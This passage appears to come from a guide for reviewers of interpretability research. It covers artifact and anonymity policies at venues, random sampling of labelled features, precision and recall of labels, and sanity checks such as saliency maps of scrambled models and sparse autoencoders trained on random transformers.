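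The *Journal of Visualization and Interaction* (JoVI) has the strictest access rule of these venues. Its *Reviewer guidelines*, as they stood in April 2024, require authors to include everything a reader needs to scrutinise the research and build on it. Reviewers must check that the material is present and accessible. If any of it doesn't open, they can stop and tell the editor, who asks the authors to fix the problem before the review continues. Reviewers don't have to rerun anything, but those who do should say so in the review.

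Any venue could copy this rule. Checking whether a display opens takes a few minutes, and the editor has to deal with a dead link while there's still time to repair it. A conference reviewer who discovers a dead link the night before the deadline will probably just review the PDF. JoVI also lets authors choose whether to be anonymous, which avoids many of the problems with hosted pages. But it covers visualisation and human-computer interaction, so much interpretability research would be outside its scope.

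Authors can also submit a display to the system demonstration tracks at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In recent years, organizers have typically asked for a short paper, a screencast and either a live demonstration or an installable package, and have let authors keep their names on the paper. This format suits a new browsing tool quite well. However, a reviewer who checks that a tool works and is useful has confirmed very little about any model examined with it.

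### Artifact evaluation and badges

Some computing conferences have a separate committee check code and data. Many follow a policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, under which a paper can earn badges for its artifacts. MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, offered three badges in 2026. Broadly, "Available" means the artifact is in a public repository, "Functional" means it is documented and runs, and "Reproducible" means the committee could obtain the paper's main results with it.

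The committee usually starts with a quick test. In the "kick-the-tires" phase at ECOOP, a programming-languages conference, reviewers check whether the artifact runs and ask the authors to fix any problems before the full assessment. This phase can be short. According to *Artifact Evaluation* from SPIN, a software-verification symposium, reviewers in 2026 had four days after bidding on artifacts to complete the first test, authors had three days to respond with possible fixes, and the full reviews were due twelve days later.

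SPIN requires artifacts for full papers about tools. Elsewhere, artifact evaluation often has no effect on acceptance. MLSys evaluates the artifacts of papers it has already accepted, and the *Call for Artifacts* for CGO, a compiler conference, says that taking part is voluntary and won't change the decision. A missing badge may therefore mean only that the authors didn't apply.

A badge is good evidence against broken code and invented numbers, but much weaker evidence for an interpretation. SPLASH, another programming-languages conference, awards its "Results Reproduced" badge if the committee can use the artifact to replicate all but some minor claims in a paper. Suppose a paper had labelled Bolukbasi and colleagues' neuron "song meaning". A committee that reran the search on the same Quora questions would get the same sentences and could award the badge, even though the label fails on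 Wikipedia. To catch the mistake, the committee would need to run the search on different text, and the artifact would need to accept that text.

Interpretability venues could adopt the quick test alone. In ten minutes, someone can check whether the display opens, the search box works and the number of items matches the paper, and the results would help all the paper's reviewers.

### Pages that identify authors or reviewers

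A hosted display can reveal its authors through its web address, the page footer, the account that owns the repository, the change history, or a username attached to each label. NeurIPS holds authors responsible for ensuring that reviewers can browse linked material anonymously, and says it will reject without review any paper that breaks its anonymity policy. Authors can reduce the risk by building a fresh copy from clean files and asking a colleague who wasn't involved to check it for names.

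An anonymized display can still reveal its authors through its content. For example, reviewers will know where a paper came from if it shows the internal features of a model whose internals only one company can access. Double-blind review has no real remedy for this. The display may also be public under the authors' names, since all three conferences allow preprints. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to search for the authors, so a reviewer whose anonymous link has stopped working should ask the area chair for a new one instead of looking for the public version.

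Links can also help authors identify reviewers, because a web server normally records each visitor's IP address, which often indicates a university or company. NeurIPS warns reviewers of this risk. ICLR tells authors that using a host that tracks visitors puts the submission at risk of rejection, and ICML bans shortened links in responses for a similar reason. An interactive display can reveal more than an ordinary page. If it loads each dashboard from the authors' server, the authors can see which features a reviewer opened, and if it has a box for testing new text, they receive whatever the reviewer typed. They could then prepare answers to criticisms before the reviewer makes them.

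The simplest solution is to give reviewers a copy that works offline. If the display needs a server, the venue can host it, as ICLR's blog track does with posts. A downloaded display contains scripts, so reviewers should treat it as untrusted code. NeurIPS recommends running submitted code in a container (which separates a program from the rest of the computer), a virtual machine or a cloud computer with no network access. Removing network access would also stop a display from sending information back to its authors.

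### Displays that change or disappear

Authors often improve a website while its paper is under review, perhaps by fixing a label, rerunning the activations or removing features that look broken. Each change may be reasonable, but the three reviewers could judge different evidence, and readers may later see something that none of them saw. ICML deals with this for code by requiring an anonymous GitHub repository to be on a branch that the authors won't modify after the deadline. The same rule would work for a display.

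Saving a web page is harder than saving a PDF. In *25th January 2024*, Willison (2024) summarises Will Crichton's argument that HTML documents aren't fully self-contained and may not look the same everywhere. Crichton proposes a restricted format, based on the one used for e-books, that avoids loading extra files over the network and keeps each interactive component self-contained. Authors can use the idea without adopting the format. They can put the scripts, fonts and data in the same folder as the page, then turn off their network connection and see what breaks.

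Any part of a display that runs the model will stop working in a saved copy. A saved Neuronpedia page, for example, could still show its list of top examples, but reviewers could not use it to test a new sentence. Authors can instead save the results for a few hundred test sentences, though reviewers will then see only sentences that the authors chose.

It also helps to print the display's checksum in the PDF. A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. Reviewers can use it to confirm that they all opened the same display, and later readers can check that they have the version the reviewers saw.

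After acceptance, ICML publishes the originally submitted supplement on OpenReview, but the proceedings don't take a supplement with the final version, so authors who want to refer to code or data in that version must supply an archival link. TMLR keeps submissions public indefinitely, including most rejected ones, and normally allows no changes to a final version. These policies do little to preserve a live website that a paper links to, because the venue archives the website's address but not its content.

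### Data and weights that are too large to upload

The 100 MB limit at NeurIPS and TMLR leaves plenty of room for code but far too little for activations. The 131,072 features and 3.1 million tokens behind the "dashboard" page make 412 billion activations, or about 825 GB at two bytes each. Most are zero, so it makes sense to store only the nonzero ones. If 50 features are active on a typical token, about 157 million activations remain. Storing each one with its feature takes six bytes, for a total of roughly 940 MB, still more than nine times the limit.

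A sample fits easily. On the same assumption, the average feature is active on 1,200 tokens, so storing every nonzero activation of 1,000 features takes about 7 MB. The complete text, stored as token IDs, adds about 13 MB, for a total of 20 MB. Because the text is complete, a reviewer can see where each feature is inactive as well as where it is active. The reviewer can then test labels on the authors' text and, if the authors drew the 1,000 features at random, estimate how many features overall are easy to describe. For most purposes, this sample is more useful than a link to a terabyte of files that reviewers are unlikely to download.

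Authors can shrink the autoencoder in the same way. Suppose it takes in activations of 2,304 numbers, a realistic size for a small language model. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for adding it back, so all 131,072 features need about 600 million weights, or 1.2 GB. The weights for 1,000 features take up about 9 MB. If the model itself is public and the autoencoder computes each feature separately, a reviewer could use those 9 MB to test the features on new text and to turn them up or down. Some autoencoders keep only the strongest few features on each token, so one feature's activity depends on the others. The reviewer would then need the whole autoencoder.

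Larger files have to go in an anonymous repository, which ICML welcomes for data. For new datasets, NeurIPS recommends a repository that offers long-term preservation and a persistent identifier, with the link anonymised during review. Authors can upload the sample for reviewers and deposit the rest for everyone else.

### Models that a company will not release

Lindsey and colleagues' graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku are public, but Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outsiders can't trace a new prompt or suppress a feature that the researchers didn't. They see only what the company exported. An export may omit most of the features, the graphs that made no sense, or the parts of a graph that pruning removed. These omissions aren't necessarily dishonest, since the researchers have to leave out a great deal to make the display readable.

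An outsider can confirm that a pattern exists in the exported items, but whether the pattern is typical depends on how the company chose them. The outsider can test the label only on the exported text and has to take the intervention results as reported. The claim that a finding holds in other models is easier to investigate, because anyone can apply the same method to an open-weight model. Success there supports the method but doesn't confirm what the researchers found in the withheld model.

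Venues differ widely in how they treat papers that withhold material. JoVI lists commercial purposes as an unacceptable reason for refusing to share. NeurIPS prefers code that reviewers can run, but lets authors explain why reviewers can't run theirs. Its examples of reasons include specialised hardware and paid software, provided that the software doesn't contain the algorithm that the paper claims as its contribution. A withheld model isn't among the examples, though the list isn't meant to be complete.

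JoVI's rule seems too strict for this field. It would exclude much of the research on the most capable models, and companies would go on publishing that research on their own sites without outside review. But a venue that accepts such papers can still ask for more than a gallery. Authors can state how many items the full set holds and what rule they used to choose which ones to export. They can also let the reviewers choose. The company submits a numbered list of all its features and a checksum of the complete data, and the reviewers send back fifty numbers. The company exports those fifty dashboards, or runs a set of prompts that the reviewers wrote, and returns the raw outputs. The checksum makes it harder to swap data after seeing the reviewers' choices, although someone would eventually have to examine the complete data to verify it.

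For data that could identify people, JoVI also accepts a protected repository that readers can access after ethical vetting. A company could similarly give a trusted outsider supervised access to a model's activations. This would be slow, and the outsider would no longer be anonymous to the company, so it suits a journal better than a conference. In any case, a reviewer can ask that the abstract distinguish what outsiders can check from what only the company can.

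### Do reviewers open any of it?

The best-known figures on code sharing come from NeurIPS 2019, which introduced a code policy and a reproducibility checklist. About three-quarters of its accepted papers came with code, up from roughly half the year before. The increase is only weak evidence that reviewers looked at the code. More recent figures on how often reviewers open code or supplements are hard to find.

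The 2026 NeurIPS review form has no question about whether the reviewer opened the code or supplement, and neither does the main-track form in ICML's instructions to reviewers. ICML considers whether code is available when making decisions, so a paper can get credit for code that nobody has opened. Authors could find out by logging visits to their display, but this tracking would expose reviewers' identities. A checkbox on the form for each level of access would be safer and would take a reviewer a few seconds.

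Until then, the only way to find out whether a venue examined a particular display is to read the reviews, which NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML all publish for accepted papers. A reviewer who names a feature that isn't in the PDF, quotes a line of the script or complains that the search box doesn't work has clearly opened more than the PDF. A review that doesn't mention the display is harder to interpret, since the reviewer may have browsed it for an hour and found nothing worth mentioning. But the rules make opening the supplement optional and reviewers have several papers to finish, so it's safer to assume that the reviewer read only the PDF.

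## Sampling the display instead of trusting chosen examples

A reviewer who only follows the paper's links into the display will see what the authors picked. Suppose a display holds 10,000 features and a person could describe only 5% of them cleanly. Those 500 clean features would fill 25 different galleries of 20. A random draw of 20 features would contain one clean feature on average. It would contain none about 36% of the time, and four or more less than 2% of the time, so even a small draw would look very different from a gallery.

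Real selections can be narrower than this. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined labels that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Only about 1,700 labels (0.6%) scored at least 0.8 on an automatic measure of quality, but that is still enough to fill 85 galleries of 20 labels each.

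*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists cherry-picking among the field's pitfalls and recommends that authors evaluate random or complete slices of the data and report negative cases. This advice is sensible, but it is a high-level guideline that gives no sample size, so a reviewer still has to decide how many items to draw and what to do with them.

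### A procedure for one hour

One person can properly examine about thirty features in an hour. The steps below assume a display of labelled features from a language model, but they also work for image models, with pictures instead of passages.

1. Write down what counts as a failure before opening anything. A workable rule is that a feature fails if no short phrase describes at least seven of the nine passages in step 3. Then draw 30 numbers from the full list of features with a random number generator, and save the seed, the starting number that lets someone else repeat the draw. (5 minutes)
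2. Keep every feature in the draw, including the dull ones and any that never activate. Replacing them would turn the random draw into another selection.
3. Cover the label. For each feature, read three of its strongest passages, three from the middle of its activation range and three weak ones. Write a short description and a verdict before going on. (40 minutes, or 80 seconds per feature)
4. Uncover the labels and mark each one as matching the description, too broad, too narrow or wrong. (5 minutes)
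5. Count the failures. Spend the remaining time testing the label that matters most to the paper on new text. (10 minutes)

Covering the label matters because someone who has just read "song meaning" will find songs in the passages and may not notice that half the passages are about something else. If the display can't hide labels, a strip of paper over the top of the screen works.

A button that opens a random feature is convenient, but the reviewer should check which features it can select. It might skip unlabeled features, for example, which are probably harder to describe than the rest.

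Verdicts also depend on who makes them. In the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, one annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, while another recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets. The annotators didn't all see the same sets, but a gap that large probably reflects some difference in how readily they see patterns. A reviewer who sees patterns too readily can roughly correct for it. Suppose a reviewer calls 24 of 30 features clean, but would also see a pattern in a third of random sets, as the annotators did on average. If the reviewer recognises every real pattern, the true share of clean features is about (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 70%, instead of 80%. Reviewers can mix in a few sets of random passages to estimate their own rate and use it in place of the one-third figure.

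### How much thirty draws can establish

If a share *p* of the features fail, a random sample of 30 contains no failures with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. So a reviewer who finds no failures in the sample can say with 95% confidence that at most about 9.5% of the features fail. In a display of 10,000 features, that could still mean about 950 failures.

The table gives the same kind of calculation for other results. The first row gives a one-sided bound, and the other rows give two-sided 95% intervals.

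| Failures in 30 random draws | Failure rate in the whole display |
|---|---|
| 0 | up to 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% to 17% |
| 3 | 2% to 27% |
| 6 | 8% to 39% |
| 10 | 17% to 53% |
| 15 | 31% to 69% |

These ranges are wide, but they are often narrow enough to judge the claim in a paper's abstract. Six failures are compatible with "most features are interpretable", since even the upper limit of 39% is a minority. They would contradict "nearly all features are interpretable" if that means more than 95%. Ten failures would leave some doubt about even "most".

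Thirty draws from a display of 30 million features are about as informative as thirty from a display of 10,000, for the same reason that a national opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. Reviewers can narrow the interval by using different seeds and pooling their counts during the discussion. If three reviewers find 18 failures in 90 draws, the interval shrinks to roughly 12% to 30%. If they find none, the upper bound falls to about 3.3%.

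A good way to report the result is "6 of 30 features drawn with seed 4127 had no describable pattern (95% interval 8% to 39%)", followed by the feature numbers. The authors can then check the same six features and dispute the reviewer's reading of them, which is more productive than arguing about whether the reviewer was too harsh in general.

The count describes only the list the reviewer drew from. Authors often remove features before building a display, sometimes for good reasons. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) started with 10,000 random features from an autoencoder with about a million. They discarded features that were too rare to supply 15 examples or that stopped activating when the surrounding text was cut short, which left 2,061. They disclose this filtering and warn that it may favour simpler features. If authors published a display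 of the 2,061 without mentioning the rest, a reviewer who sampled it at random would learn nothing about roughly four-fifths of the original 10,000. Reviewers should ask how many features the authors removed and why.

The sampling method can also change what the average means. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because later layers usually contain more units. This reasonably gives every layer equal weight, but the average then describes a typical layer rather than a typical unit. For attribution graphs, it is usually better to sample prompts, because thirty boxes sampled from one successful graph only show how the method did on one prompt.

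### Looking below the strongest examples

The strongest activations on a dashboard tend to share a clearer theme than the weaker ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature whose strongest activations relate to nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones relate to international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but only some of its weaker examples relate to spacecraft. The paper describes this loss of focus as common. A reviewer who read only the strongest examples would have approved the label "nuclear weapons" for the first feature, though the broader label "international conflict" might suit it well.

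In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much people learn from the strongest examples. They showed participants images that activated a unit of the image model InceptionV1 very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. Participants were right 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% of the time when they were the synthetic images that researchers often publish. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no reference images did little better.

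These scores are impressive, but the researchers deliberately made the task as easy as possible by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on 767 randomly chosen units from nine models. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time on the easy version.

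For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues then drew the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell close to guessing when they were synthetic. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, so the harder test did not use weak activations. Units that people found easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder one. The researchers also checked whether the less extreme images could trigger some separate behaviour of the unit, which would make the harder test unfair, and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top.

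The percentages are for single units in image classifiers, and there's no reason to expect the same percentages for features in a current language model. But someone can probably still recognise a language model feature's top examples without understanding what it does the rest of the time. This is why two-thirds of the passages in the hour-long procedure have middling or weak activations. If a display has only the top twenty examples, the reviewer can't check these weaker activations and should say so in the review.

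Borowski and colleagues also compared hand-picked units with random ones and found only a small, statistically insignificant difference in people's scores. This is a reason not to worry too much about selection, but it doesn't show that selection never matters, since the comparison involved ten participants, used only the easy task and left little room for improvement above 92%. Still, authors who choose their examples aren't necessarily hiding a bad display. If a random sample supports their claim, the reviewer should report that too.

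### Precision and recall

Testing a label means treating the feature as a detector for whatever the label describes. It can make two kinds of mistake, activating on text that doesn't fit the label or staying inactive on text that does. Two standard measures capture these:

- precision = (text that activates the feature and fits the label) / (all text that activates the feature)
- recall = (text that activates the feature and fits the label) / (all text that fits the label)

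A page of top examples doesn't show a feature's overall precision or its recall. It leaves out the cases where the concept is present but the feature doesn't activate, which lower recall, and it shows precision only for the strongest activations, which are usually a small minority.

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, and its label fits 98% of the 100 strongest activations, 80% of the next 300 and 25% of the 600 weakest. A reader who checks only the 100 at the top of the page would estimate the label's precision at 98%, but over all 1,000 tokens it is only about 49%. Authors may reply that weak activations have little effect on the model, which is often fair. If the average activations in the three groups are 8, 4 and 1, weighting each token by its activation raises the precision to 73%. Authors could also count only activations above some threshold, but raising the threshold usually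 lowers recall, because it excludes relevant text on which the feature was only weakly active. They should report precision and recall at the same threshold.

Recall is harder to measure than precision, because most text has nothing to do with any given label. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in the study of the Arabic feature, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random tokens would expect to see about one Arabic token. It's more practical to start with the label and find or write text that fits it.

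Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels drawn at random from the 1,700 that were supposed to be the best, the top 0.6%. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fit each label. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label. Even for these labels, the neurons responded on average to 64% of the text that fit, and only 50% of the text that activated them fit. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but missed one about Thursday. The labels still had some value, because they scored 0.56 on the combined F1 measure, while random pairings of labels and neurons scored zero.

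By the definitions above, those figures are a recall of 64% and a precision of 50%. Huang and colleagues use the two terms the other way round because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. Reviewers comparing papers should check which definitions each one uses.

Such labels got high scores because the automatic score used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. For example, a neuron might respond to "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half the label is wrong, but this can lower the score only if a random passage mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand mentions it, that will happen about 0.5% of the time. Among the 300 labels, the automatic score had almost no correlation with F1 (−0.1), though all the scores were high, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

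Sparse autoencoder features are in many ways cleaner than neurons, but they introduce a new reason for low recall. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies a feature that responds to words starting with S. The feature has an F1 of 0.81, and its top examples would convince almost anyone. But it stays inactive on the word "short", even though the model encodes that "short" starts with S.

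The training penalty on active features causes this. An autoencoder could represent "short" with two active features, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. It can instead add a little of the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leave the general feature off. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty is smaller. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They confirmed it by removing the "short" feature, which damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. After they took out the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

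They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the number of active features didn't solve the underlying problem. Autoencoders with few active features tended to have high precision and low recall, and those with many tended to have the reverse. More recent research still treats absorption as an open problem. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures it for families of concepts as well as first letters, and the survey by Barez and colleagues includes it among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

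Tian and colleagues give the best recent estimate of how common low recall is, and it's fairly encouraging. They didn't use written labels, because a bad label can make a feature seem to fail. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones and counted how many of those also activated it. Of 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (1.7%) responded to a fifth or fewer.

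The smaller figure is more reliable. With only ten passages per feature, a feature that responds to 70% of similar text would score 50% or lower about 15% of the time by chance, but would almost never score 20% or lower. Bad test passages don't seem to explain the failures. Raters who didn't know where each passage came from judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, close to the 83% for passages that had activated the feature.

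Average response rates fell from 92–94% in autoencoders with about 65,000 features to 85–87% in those with about a million. Large displays most need sampling, but their features also seem somewhat less reliable. The figures exclude the features that Tian and colleagues had discarded, so the rates for a complete display could be quite different.

A reviewer can run a crude version of this test in the last ten minutes of the hour. The reviewer needs ten short phrases that fit the label, in varied wording and preferably including some unusual cases, plus a few near misses. If the feature responds to seven of the ten, the 95% interval for its recall is about 35% to 93%, assuming the phrases are a fair sample of what the label covers. Ten phrases are therefore enough to catch a bad failure but not to certify a good label. If the display has no box for new text, the reviewer can put the phrases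 in the report and ask the authors for the activations, a short list of numbers that fits in a text-only response.

### Changing the text

Drawing features at random doesn't help if the text behind all of their dashboards is unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this with the neuron whose top examples were about songs in text from Quora and about dated events in text from Wikipedia. They found that each of their four collections of text occupied its own region of the model's activation space, so the strongest examples for any neuron came from a different region in each collection. Sentences close together in that space tend to be similar, so each collection's top examples looked like a coherent pattern.

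Unusual sentences were also overrepresented in the neurons' top-ten lists. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same odd passages on different dashboards should suspect that outliers are overrepresented there too. But outliers didn't fully explain the apparent patterns, which persisted after the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

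Another of their tests shows roughly how many associations hold when the text changes. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, they checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of the neuron-token pairs within a single collection, but of only 1.9% in all four collections. That is still more than chance would produce, so some associations were general, but someone who looked at only one collection could not have told which.

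This research dates from 2021 and concerns single neurons in the last layer of an early model, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for a modern sparse autoencoder. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reasonably replies that neurons which promote one particular next token are less likely to change meaning between datasets. Its prompts come from at least two parts of the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly only in a specific context. Using two sources is better than using one, especially if they are as different as novels and computer code, though two samples of web pages would add much less.

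The easiest check for a reviewer is to find out which text the authors used for the dashboards. If it was a single collection, the reviewer can ask them to rerun the same 30 features on a different one, using the saved seed. The authors only have to run the model over new text, not retrain it, and they can report in a sentence or two how many of the labels still fit.

### When a chosen example is enough

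Authors sometimes object that a striking example is important however they found it. They're right when the example supports an existence claim, such as that a model sometimes works out the state before naming its capital, or when it is a counterexample. A feature's failure to respond to "short" is enough to refute the claim that it responds to every word starting with S. Similarly, a reliable way to make a safety system fail is worth reporting even if the researchers spent months looking for it.

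Even then, the authors need to show that the example isn't a coincidence. If they test 10,000 features and each has a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass. They can guard against this by repeating the test for the chosen feature on new text or prompts. It also helps to know how many candidates they examined, since the best of five is much less likely to be a fluke than the best of 10,000.

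A chosen example still can't show that a pattern is typical. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on sparse autoencoders using public ones for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic findings, including changing a model's output by turning features up. But the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context, and they had trouble telling apart features with similar themes. They concluded that the method gives compelling demonstrations in selected cases but often lacks the systematic reliability that safety-critical uses require. Their results suggest that someone who saw only the examples would expect the method to work more consistently than it does, though they don't show that Anthropic's examples were wrong, because the original model is private and they couldn't test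 it.

Chosen examples are also weak evidence for a label's accuracy or for a claim about other models. Chanin and colleagues handle this well in their research on absorption. They use "short" to explain absorption and show that it happens, then measure how often it happens across all 26 letters and hundreds of autoencoders. If a paper includes only an example, a reviewer can accept the example and ask for either a count or a claim limited to the case examined.

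## Testing whether the pattern comes from the model

A random draw shows how common a pattern is in a display, but not whether it comes from the model. The pattern may already be in the photographs or text that the authors fed in, or the drawing method or the viewer may have added it. Reviewers can check with a null baseline, where the authors run the same method on a case with nothing to find and the reviewer sees whether the pattern still appears. Two other tests often take so little work that reviewers can request them. The authors can redraw a two-dimensional map under different settings, and the reviewer can predict the result of an intervention before reading it.

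### Heat maps of a scrambled model

A *saliency map* is a heat map, usually laid over a photograph, that is meant to show which pixels mattered to a model's answer. The simplest kind plots the gradient, which measures how much the score for an answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps change when the model loses everything it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, working back from the output, and redrew the maps at each stage. They did the same with smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes.

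In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to their correct labels should look very different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from one of the network's last layers, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Randomizing the weights barely changed its maps, which also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model.

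Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave a mixed result that is more worrying for anyone who judges by eye. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling. But when Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by importance, counting evidence against the answer as negative, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods roughly multiply each pixel's value by its gradient:

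importanceᵢ = pixelᵢ × gradientᵢ

If a pixel's value is zero, its importance is zero whatever the gradient is. For a white digit on a black background of zeros, the map can be nonzero only on the digit, so even random gradients produce a picture of the digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the weight test depends on the images. It uses pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps looked clearly different from those of a random model. Guided Backpropagation's maps therefore depend on the model in at least some cases. A reviewer judging a heat map should ask for images that contain something prominent that the model ought to ignore. With a photograph of one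 bird on a plain background, the reviewer can't tell whether the map highlights the bird because the model used it or because the bird has edges.

### Clean features from models that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

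- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread;
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input and output;
- a control, in which the model was trained but received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

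For each autoencoder, they drew 100 features at random. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label for each feature from its top examples. The model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the label whether the feature had been active on those tokens. Guessing would score 0.5 on this task, and a perfect score is 1.

The trained and random models scored much closer to each other than to the control. The result held across model sizes and when Heap and colleagues repeated some experiments with ten times as much text. Even a tiny autoencoder, which reconstructed the model's activity noticeably worse, got similar label scores.

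They suspected that the features were still different in kind, and measured how widely each feature spread its activity over the vocabulary. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained models had a group of features that were both active on many different tokens and accurately labeled.

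The paper prints a few randomly chosen features from the largest model. For each of the nine from the random versions, the top examples are built around a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". One feature's top examples contain "Stark", taken from Starkville, the name of a lighting company, and Tony Stark. Its automatic label describes people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only the label would conclude that a model with random weights had a concept of authority.

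However, two of the three features from the trained model also look like single-word features, for "Security" and "Development". A reviewer who compared a handful of dashboards could easily fail to tell the trained model from the random ones, although the difference is clear in the entropy of the whole sample.

Random weights can produce tidy features because text is already structured. Suppose the numbers entering a layer are **x** = D**z**, where **z** is a long list of mostly inactive properties of the text, such as which word is present, and D mixes them together. A layer that multiplies by random weights W turns this into W**x** = (WD)**z**. This changes how the properties are mixed but leaves the sparse list **z** unchanged, so an autoencoder can still find it. Real layers do more than multiply, and Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that a random network may also make its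 input look sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or adding to it matters more.

### Autoencoders that barely learn

Comparing a trained model with one that has random weights tests whether the model's training matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained models but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. One baseline set each feature's direction randomly and kept it fixed. Another did the same with the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions started random and could move only a limited distance.

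The paper's main results look bad for fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.87 for the accuracy of automatic labels, against 0.90 for the trained autoencoders. On causal editing, which tries to change one fact about a subject without changing others, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

But the version that came this close was soft-frozen, so its directions were not entirely random. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction of length 1 that turns that far has a learned component of length 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, causal editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained autoencoders. In another design, the share of the activity's variance that the autoencoder could reproduce fell from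 0.85 to 0.58. These measures do detect learning, although an autoencoder can score fairly well with little of it.

Their simulation is a cleaner test because they generated the data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They trained four types of autoencoder on it. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a paper's features are the right ones.

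Authors can usually train a baseline of this kind, even during a conference's response period. Each autoencoder in the study, for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics card. The most useful request is for 30 random features from the baseline, mixed with 30 from the real autoencoder, so that the reviewer can judge them without knowing which is which. If the reviewer calls 24 of the real features and 20 of the baseline features clean, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +36 percentage points. This result would be too weak to support a claim that the model's training produced the clean features, even though 24 out of 30 seems high by itself.

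### Images that the drawing method makes

The pattern in a synthetic image, also called a feature visualization, can come from the method used to generate the image. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose feature visualizations are unrelated to how the units respond to photographs.

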